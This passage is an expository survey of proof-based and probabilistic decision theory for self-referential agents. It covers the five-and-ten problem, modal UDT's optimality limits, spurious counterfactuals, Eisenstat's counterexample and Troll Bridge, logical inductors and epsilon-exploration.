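Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the 5". The only alternative is the 10, so "not F" means that the agent takes the 10. The outcomes, from best to worst, are 10 dollars and 5 dollars.

Suppose the agent tests the 5-dollar bill first. It asks whether PA proves "if I take the 5, I get 10". The world pays 10 only to an agent that takes the 10, so this conditional amounts to "if F, then not F", which is equivalent to "not F". The agent therefore takes the 5 if PA proves that it does not. If PA has no such proof, the agent asks whether taking the 10 brings 10. PA proves this from the code of the world, so the agent takes the 10. The whole procedure reduces to one equation:

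*F is equivalent to □(not F).*

To solve the equation, suppose that □(not F) holds. PA can then prove that "not F" is provable, and from this and the equation it proves F. PA therefore proves both F and "not F", so it is inconsistent. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves "not F", and the equation makes F true. So F is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". The agent takes the 5 at level 0 and the 10 at every higher level.

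PA is consistent, so the agent takes the 10. PA can't prove that the agent will, because this would amount to PA proving its own consistency. "The agent takes the 10" is a Gödel sentence, since it is equivalent to the claim that it is unprovable.

If the agent tests the 10-dollar bill first, it starts by checking whether taking the 10 brings 10 dollars. It does, so the agent takes the 10, and PA can prove that it does so by following the code. PA then also proves that taking the 5 would bring any outcome at all, such as 10 dollars or nothing. These spurious counterfactuals do no harm, because the search is already over. They disappear if the list of outcomes starts with one that neither bill brings, such as a million dollars. The agent still takes the 10, but PA can no longer prove that it does.

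| Agent | "The agent takes the 5" is equivalent to | Action | Can PA prove the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 on any proof that favours it | □("the agent takes the 5") | Takes the 5 | Yes |
| Modal UDT, 5 tested first | □("the agent does not take the 5") | Takes the 10 | No |
| Modal UDT, 10 tested first | A contradiction | Takes the 10 | Yes |

The equation for the agent that takes the 5 differs by a single "not" from the equation for modal UDT when it tests the 5 first. The first equation is of the Henkin type. A proof that the agent takes the 5 would lead it to take the 5, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The second is of the Gödel type. A proof that the agent does not take the 5 would lead it to take the 5, so the proof would refute itself, and PA has none. FairBot's equation against its copy is also of the Henkin type, though there the self-fulfilling proof leads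 to cooperation, so an equation's type shows whether the action depends on a proof that the agent will take it, but not whether the action is good.

### When modal UDT is optimal

The result in the five-and-ten problem generalises to fair worlds, where the reward depends only on the action taken. Researchers call such decision problems extensional, and provably extensional if GL can prove that they are fair. A world that only runs the agent, without checking what is provable about it, is always provably extensional.

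Even in such a world, PA may be too weak to prove what each action leads to. Suppose an agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a box that holds 10 dollars if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise. PA is consistent, so the box holds 10 dollars, but modal UDT takes the 5 if it uses PA and tests the box first. At level 0 the answer to every question is yes, so the agent takes the box and the box is empty. PA therefore cannot prove that taking the box yields 10 dollars.

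A stronger theory solves this. Barasz and colleagues write PA+1 for PA with the added axiom "PA is consistent", PA+2 for PA+1 with the added axiom "PA+1 is consistent", and so on. When the agent searches for proofs in PA+n, only the levels from n upwards count. With PA+1, level 0 no longer counts, so the agent can prove that the box is full, and it takes the box.

For every provably extensional problem, there is some n for which modal UDT using PA+n gets the best outcome that any action brings. A formula without variables can state what each action brings, and its truth value stops changing after finitely many levels, so PA+n proves the correct outcome of every action if n is large enough. The agent then either finds the proof about the best action or stops earlier at a proof of an outcome at least as good. Since PA+n is sound, the agent gets the outcome it has proved.

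An earlier version of the result needed a special axiom for each problem, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff noticed that adding consistency axioms is enough, as *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports. The post also shows that, on a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival agent defined in GL if modal UDT's theory can prove the rival's action and payoff. The same action would give both agents the same outcome, so a proof of the rival's payoff gives modal UDT a proof of its own payoff for that action. An added note says that the optimality result should also hold for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken explicitly.

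The result assumes that there are finitely many actions and outcomes, that GL can describe both the agent and the world, and that the agent has an oracle for a sound theory. The designer must also choose n to suit the problem.

### Problems built against one agent

No single n is large enough for every problem, because for any agent of this kind one can construct a provably extensional world in which it fails. Researchers call such a world an evil decision problem. An agent in this world receives 5 dollars if it takes the action that one particular agent, the target, would take there, and 10 dollars if it takes a different one. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that the world is well defined, even though its description refers to the target's behaviour in that world.

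The target always gets 5, since its action always matches its own. If there are two actions and the target is modal UDT using PA, it finds no proof that either action brings 10. It then finds proofs that each brings 5, so it takes whichever it tests first. A program that always takes the other action gets 10.

Modal UDT with the same search order also gets 10 here if it uses PA+2, because PA+2 proves what the target does. This agrees with the optimality result, which allows the designer to choose the theory after seeing the problem. But the agent using PA+2 has an evil problem of its own, and so do the agents using PA+3, PA+4 and so on.

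Evil problems limit optimality in general and don't depend on self-fulfilling proofs. The target's theorems describe its options well. If the target had returned the other action, the world would have determined this and the payoff would still have been 5. A different program could get more, but the target could not have done so by choosing differently. The rival also does better partly because it answers a question slightly too hard for the target.

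### A box that is empty only if the agent provably leaves it

The optimality result does not apply when the outcome depends on what is provable about the agent. One example is the earlier choice between 5 dollars and a box that holds 10 dollars unless PA proves that the agent does not take the box. A program that always takes the box gets 10 dollars. Modal UDT using PA takes the 5 dollars, although its code contains no chicken rule.

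If the agent tests the box first, it takes the box at level 0. Everything is provable at that level, including that the agent does not take the box, so the box is empty. At every higher level, the agent takes the 5. Since the agent takes the box only at level 0, where the box is empty, PA proves "if I take the box, I get nothing". The agent also takes the 5 if it tests the 5 first.

A self-fulfilling proof is the cause here. The box is full, but the agent leaves it alone because of a theorem about it, and the theorem is true because the agent leaves the box alone. Modal UDT avoids spurious proofs of high payoffs, and it avoids spurious proofs of low payoffs when PA can also prove a better payoff for the same action. In this world PA cannot prove a better payoff for taking the box, so the misleading theorem is the only one available about that action.

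Nothing in the agent's theorems shows that anything is wrong. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, 0 for the box and 5 for the bill, and the agent takes the action with the larger payoff. The same was true in the earlier example, where the box was full if PA was consistent, but there PA+1 was enough to correct the mistake.

In this world, an agent that uses the stronger theory PA+1 gets the 10 if the box still depends on PA and the agent tests the box first. If it tests the 5 first, it takes the 5. If the box depends on PA+1 too, the agent takes the 5 in either order.

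The agent can also use a stronger theory for each new search. Later searches can then use the fact that the earlier ones found nothing, because their theory proves the earlier theories consistent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* calls this escalating modal UDT and shows that even a much stronger theory can fail to predict such an agent. It also shows that in worlds where the stronger theory does predict the agent, a program that always takes the same action can do better than the agent. The example of this has payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, like the problem with the box.

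### Predictors that use proofs

Many worlds that ask what is provable about the agent cause trouble without any self-fulfilling proof. Consider Newcomb's problem with a predictor that puts the million in the large box only if PA proves that the agent takes that box alone. A program that always takes one box gets the million. For modal UDT using PA, with taking one box tested first, the levels work out like this:

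| Level | Action | Large box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | Full | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | Both boxes | Full | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | Both boxes | Empty | 1,000 |
| 3 | One box | Empty | 0 |
| 4 and above | The default | Empty | 1,000 or 0 |

Each action has different payoffs at different levels, so PA cannot prove a payoff for either. Modal UDT therefore takes its default action, and gets 1,000 dollars if the default is taking both boxes and nothing otherwise. If it tests taking both boxes first, it takes one box and gets nothing. When the predictor runs the agent instead of searching for a proof, the problem is extensional and modal UDT gets the million.

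No agent defined in GL can handle all such predictors, as two simple worlds show. In both, the agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*. One world gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes *a*, and the other gives it if PA proves that the agent takes *b*. A program that always takes *a* wins in the first world, and a program that always takes *b* wins in the second.

To win in both worlds, an agent has to take *a* in one and *b* in the other, and PA has to prove that it does. PA can prove this only if the agent takes the right action in each world at every level, including level 0. But an agent of this kind learns about its world only through what is provable, and at level 0 every sentence counts as provable. It therefore takes the same action in both worlds at level 0, so PA can't prove that it takes *a* in one and *b* in the other. This argument doesn't depend on how the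 agent compares its actions, so a better conditional would not help.

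## A bad prediction that survives the repairs: the bridge problem and agents with probabilities

The chicken rule and modal UDT's search order both protect an agent from harmful proofs that it will avoid an action. But PA may still prove in another way that a good action leads to a bad payoff. The agent then rejects that action, although PA never proves that it will.

### A bad payoff for an action PA cannot rule out

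Sam Eisenstat's *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives an example. Its world is almost the same as the earlier choice between 5 dollars and a box that holds 10 dollars if PA is consistent:

```
U():
    if A() = 1: return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
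```

The agent asks its oracle only whether action 1 provably brings 10, since action 2 obviously brings 5. The world is fair, because the consistency of PA does not depend on the agent. PA is consistent, so any program that returns 1 gets 10, but this agent returns 2 and gets 5.

As with the box, PA cannot prove that action 1 brings 10. Eisenstat's example shows that PA even proves that action 1 brings 0.

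Let Q be the sentence "A()=1 implies U()=0". Suppose that Q is provable, and that the agent takes action 1. Then:

1. The agent must have found a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10", because its code gives it no other way to return 1.
2. U() returns only one number, so this proof and the proof of Q together show that the agent does not take action 1.
3. PA can also prove that the agent does take action 1, by checking the proof from step 1 and following the code of A().
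4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and U() returns 0.

So if Q is provable, Q is true. PA can carry out this argument, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q.

Eisenstat's own proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead. If the agent takes action 1, PA proves that the agent takes it and that the payoff is 10. But action 1 yields 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

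PA still cannot prove that the agent does not take action 1. If it could, it could also prove "A()=1 implies U()=10", because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent would find that proof and take action 1, and PA would have proved something false. PA does prove the statement "the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent". In terms of the levels used for modal UDT, the agent takes action 1 at level 0 and action 2 at every level above.

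Q is a spurious counterfactual, since it is true only because the agent does not take action 1. But its proof doesn't use that fact, so a filter that rejected every conditional whose "if" part PA can refute would let Q through.

### What the chicken rule changes

Adding the chicken rule to this agent helps only if the agent checks its actions in the right order.

Suppose the agent first checks whether PA proves that it does not take action 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency, so it cannot prove that action 1 brings 10. The agent takes action 2, as before. PA also still proves Q, because the agent could take action 1 only after finding a proof that it won't or a proof that doing so brings 10, and either proof would mean that PA is inconsistent.

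Now suppose the agent checks action 2 first. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the first check would succeed and the agent would take action 2. Therefore, if the agent takes action 1, PA must be consistent, and action 1 yields 10. PA can prove this, so the agent finds a proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10", takes action 1 and gets 10.

| Action checked first | If PA were inconsistent | Payoff PA proves for action 1 | What the agent does |
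|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent would take 1 and get 0 | 0 | Takes 2 and gets 5 |
| 2 | The agent would take 2 and get 5 | 10 | Takes 1 and gets 10 |

Modal UDT, which takes the 5 if it tests the box first, likewise gets the 10 if it tests the 5 first.

This repair is fragile because the designer has to know beforehand which action depends on the consistency of PA. Neither order helps with the earlier box that is empty only if PA proves that the agent leaves it, although that world is unfair. In Eisenstat's world, an agent that uses PA+1 instead of PA gets the 10 in either order.

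### Short proofs and genuine consequences

Eisenstat was looking for a counterexample to a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant made at a MIRI workshop. Suppose PA has a much shorter proof of "if P then Q" than of "if P then not Q". According to the conjecture, Q is then a genuine counterfactual consequence of P, meaning that Q really would hold if P did. The conjecture was informal because nobody had a usable definition of "genuine". It offered only a sufficient condition, but even that would have let agents recognise some trustworthy conditionals.

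In Eisenstat's example, PA proves that action 1 brings 0. PA has no proof of any length that action 1 brings something else, because the two proofs together would prove that the agent does not take action 1. The conjecture implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Both conclusions seem wrong, because a program's output should not affect whether arithmetic is consistent.

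Eisenstat answers the objection that the example compares a proof with no proof at all, rather than a short proof with a long one, by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The proof of Q is still short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10" must be longer than n, because the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1, and PA would prove that this action brings both 0 and 10. A longer proof does exist, which traces the agent's run, shows that the agent returns 2, and concludes vacuously that returning 1 would bring 10. So the conditional that seems right has only a spurious proof, even though the one that seems wrong has a short proof that isn't vacuous.

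Few people have reliable intuitions about impossible events, so the intuition here may be wrong, but Eisenstat defends it by looking at how the proof works. The proof search causes the action, but the proof of Q runs backwards, from the action to a successful search. This is logically valid, but it is the wrong way to work out what an action would cause. Eisenstat adds that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to cutting the links between an action and its causes on a causal diagram. The diagnosis is convincing, but it does not include a repair.

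In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The revised method gives each statement a score that is close to 1 if its shortest proof is much shorter than the shortest proof of its negation. For Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire takes both "PA is consistent" and "A()=1" as axioms. These contradict each other, so every statement has a proof, but the proofs differ in length. "U()=10" follows in a few lines from the code of U(). The shortest proof of "U()=0" seems to use the second incompleteness theorem, so "U()=10" correctly gets the higher score.

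The scores are less useful when the contradiction has a short proof, because every statement and its negation then have short proofs too. LaVictoire thought the scores might still describe mathematics in which Fermat's Last Theorem is false, since the proof of that theorem is very long. He was not confident in the revised conjecture, and according to an update to the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to it as well.

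### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski retold Eisenstat's example as a story called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. If it crosses and PA is consistent, it gets 10. If it stays where it is, it gets 0. Like Eisenstat's agent, it crosses only if it can prove that it will get 10 by crossing.

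The proof is the same as before, with different payoffs. PA proves "if I cross, I get −10", so the agent stays and gets 0. PA is consistent, so the troll would not have blown up the bridge if the agent had crossed.

On one reading, the agent reasons badly because it treats crossing the bridge as if doing so could make arithmetic inconsistent. Demski compares it to a chess player who sees that sacrificing the queen forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players give up their queen, that a weak player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. But the player has to settle whether the move is good before treating it as evidence of weakness.

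On the other reading, the agent is right to distrust itself. It would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe. Such a proof would also prove the consistency of PA, so PA would be inconsistent and the bridge would fall. This reasoning is valid, so an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect a collapse.

The second reading defends the decision to stay well. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. But it would also stay if it had no theorem about crossing, so the lack of a safety proof does not justify its certainty that the bridge would fall. The observer's inference also differs from the agent's, because the observer is explaining an action that has already begun, while the agent is still choosing. The chicken rule also counts against the second reading. An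 agent that uses the same theory but checks staying first can prove that crossing is safe, so the refusal to cross does not come from a considered judgement about how far to trust PA.

An agent that can accept a small risk makes a better test, which requires replacing proofs with probabilities.

### Conditioning on an action that will not happen

An agent with probabilities usually rates an action by its expected utility *given* that it takes the action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A:

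P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not take A, both numbers on the right are 0. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the expected utility of A is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined. In the standard Bayesian account, every logical truth has probability 1, so an agent that knows its own deterministic code is certain of its action. Benson-Tilsen describes this as the probabilistic form of spurious counterfactuals. When PA proves that an action is not taken, it also proves every payoff for that action, whereas the probability formula gives none.

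Demski's second version of Troll Bridge avoids the division by adding a probabilistic chicken rule. Its agent follows three rules:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if they are equal.

The troll now destroys the bridge only if rule 1 makes the agent cross. Assume that the agent gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, and that PA can prove this about the agent. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so rule 3 never makes it cross. If it crosses, it does so because of rule 1, and the troll destroys the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10, and the agent stays.

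This is worse than the first version, because the agent should be able to weigh the danger. If it thought the bridge had one chance in a thousand of falling, the expected utility of crossing would be 9.98. Instead, the agent is certain the bridge would fall. Even if a collapse meant losing only a millionth of a point, the agent would give up the 10 points for a safe crossing to avoid it.

Two things weaken the example. The troll now looks at the agent's reason for crossing, which makes the world unfair, and the argument assumes that the agent's probabilities already reflect every proof in PA. One critic pointed out that a real agent may not have found the proof about the bridge, and that Löb's theorem does not apply if "provable" means only "provable by this agent's search". Demski had already argued that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. Bounded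 versions of Löb's theorem make this plausible, but someone would have to check that the agent meets their conditions.

### Small probabilities

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by keeping the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do. Even if the agent knows its code perfectly, it cannot be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has a probability above zero, so every action's expected utility is defined.

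The expected utility can still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent in the five-and-ten problem gives probability 0.999 to taking the 5 and 0.001 to taking the 10. It divides the 0.001 into 0.0009 for "I take the 10 and get 0" and 0.0001 for "I take the 10 and get 10". Its expected payoff from taking the 10 is then 1 dollar, so it takes the 5. If it divided the 0.001 the other way, the expected payoff would be 9 dollars, and it would take the 10. The two sets of beliefs hardly differ, and as long as the agent takes the 5, nothing it observes can show which is better.

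Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the uncertainty itself causes the mistake. An agent almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. An agent that goes left for this reason makes much the same mistake as the agent at the bridge, because it treats an ordinary action as a sign that something is wrong with it. They add that uncertainty about the situation doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

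### A trader who never loses

Garrabrant (2017) gives a more detailed example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which programs called traders buy and sell bets on the statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. A trader that bets badly loses money and, as a result, its power to move prices.

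In each round, an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected payoffs of taking the 5 and taking the 10, then takes whichever has the higher expectation. Garrabrant describes a logical inductor with which the agent takes the 5 in every round, instead of learning to take the 10 as one would hope.

One trader starts with most of the money and spends it all on conditional bets, which are void if their condition does not come true. Some of these bets set the expected payoff of taking the 5 at 5, and the others set the expected payoff of taking the 10 at a lower number, such as 0, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are correct and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. No other trader has enough money to change the prices much.

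This works like the earlier "evil" probability function, which was also never contradicted by an outcome because it was wrong only about the action the agent did not take. Here, though, the agent keeps learning every round, and its learning method corrects every other kind of persistent error.

A reader suggested giving money to new traders who would bet that each action has at least a small chance of happening. The reply was that the rich trader would lose nothing, because a bet is void unless its condition comes true, whatever the market expects. Another commenter noted that the plain five-and-ten problem is easy to solve because the real payoffs are provable. An inductor that gives probability 1 to statements already proved, and keeps its probabilities logically consistent, leads the agent to take the 10. The example is meant to illustrate harder problems, in which the agent has to learn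 the payoffs because it can't prove them. It is also a worst case, since it begins with a hostile trader who is already rich.

*Counterfactual Induction* builds the idea of judging counterfactuals by proof length into a variant of logical induction. This method gives defined answers about impossible situations, but has to replace ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of valuation.

### Random exploration

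Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever payoff it expects. Each time it takes the 10, the rich trader loses money on its bets that the payoff would be low. Garrabrant reports that the agent then learns to take the 10 in all but a small proportion of rounds, and that this proportion depends on ε.

Exploration is the counterpart of the chicken rule, which makes the agent take any action it can prove it will avoid. Exploration makes the agent take any action it would otherwise almost never take. Both work only if the agent cannot predict its own action. If it knew in which rounds it would explore, it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest that the agent explore by taking a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

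Unlike an agent with the chicken rule, an exploring agent actually takes the bad actions. With ε at 1%, an agent that makes a thousand decisions takes any given action about ten times just to explore, and one of those actions might be disastrous.

Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action may have different results when the agent takes it at random. Suppose two copies of an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used earlier, and both usually cooperate. If they explore separately, a copy that defects at random almost always meets one that cooperates, and gets 3 instead of 2. Each copy learns to defect, and both then get 1. If the copies explored in the same rounds and in the same way, a defecting copy would always meet another defector and get 1, so they would learn to keep cooperating. But this requires the copies to share their source of randomness.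 Garrabrant's opponent is a different program of similar power that tries to imitate the agent, and it cannot foresee when the agent will explore, so the agent learns to defect and the opponent learns to predict this.

The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is the agent's own logical inductor. The agent keeps the bill it takes and also gets a large bonus for being predicted to take the 5. Let the bonus be 100 dollars times the probability that the inductor gives to its taking the 5:

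| What the agent usually does | Payoff for taking the 5 | Payoff for taking the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 5 | About 105 | About 110 |
| Takes the 10 | About 5 | About 10 |

In both rows, taking the 10 earns 5 dollars more than taking the 5, because an exploratory choice does not change the prediction. The agent learns to take the 10 and gets about 10 dollars in each round, whereas an agent that reliably took the 5 would get about 105. A predictor that could foresee the exploration would remove this problem. Exploring with the 5 would then earn the bonus, and the agent would learn to take the 5.

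Demski and Garrabrant give an everyday version. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go well for the guard, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing goes well would become the kind of person the interviewer turns away.

Exploration does not get the agent across the troll's bridge either. In Demski's version, the troll destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. He claims, without writing out the proof, that an agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 in each round, until it finds the proof that crossing is bad and stops. A simpler agent that learns only from its rewards doesn't prove anything, so it can't be stopped this way. It keeps crossing and earning 10 if it starts out expecting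 the crossing to go well, but if it starts out expecting the crossing to go badly, it crosses only to explore, and the troll destroys the bridge every time.
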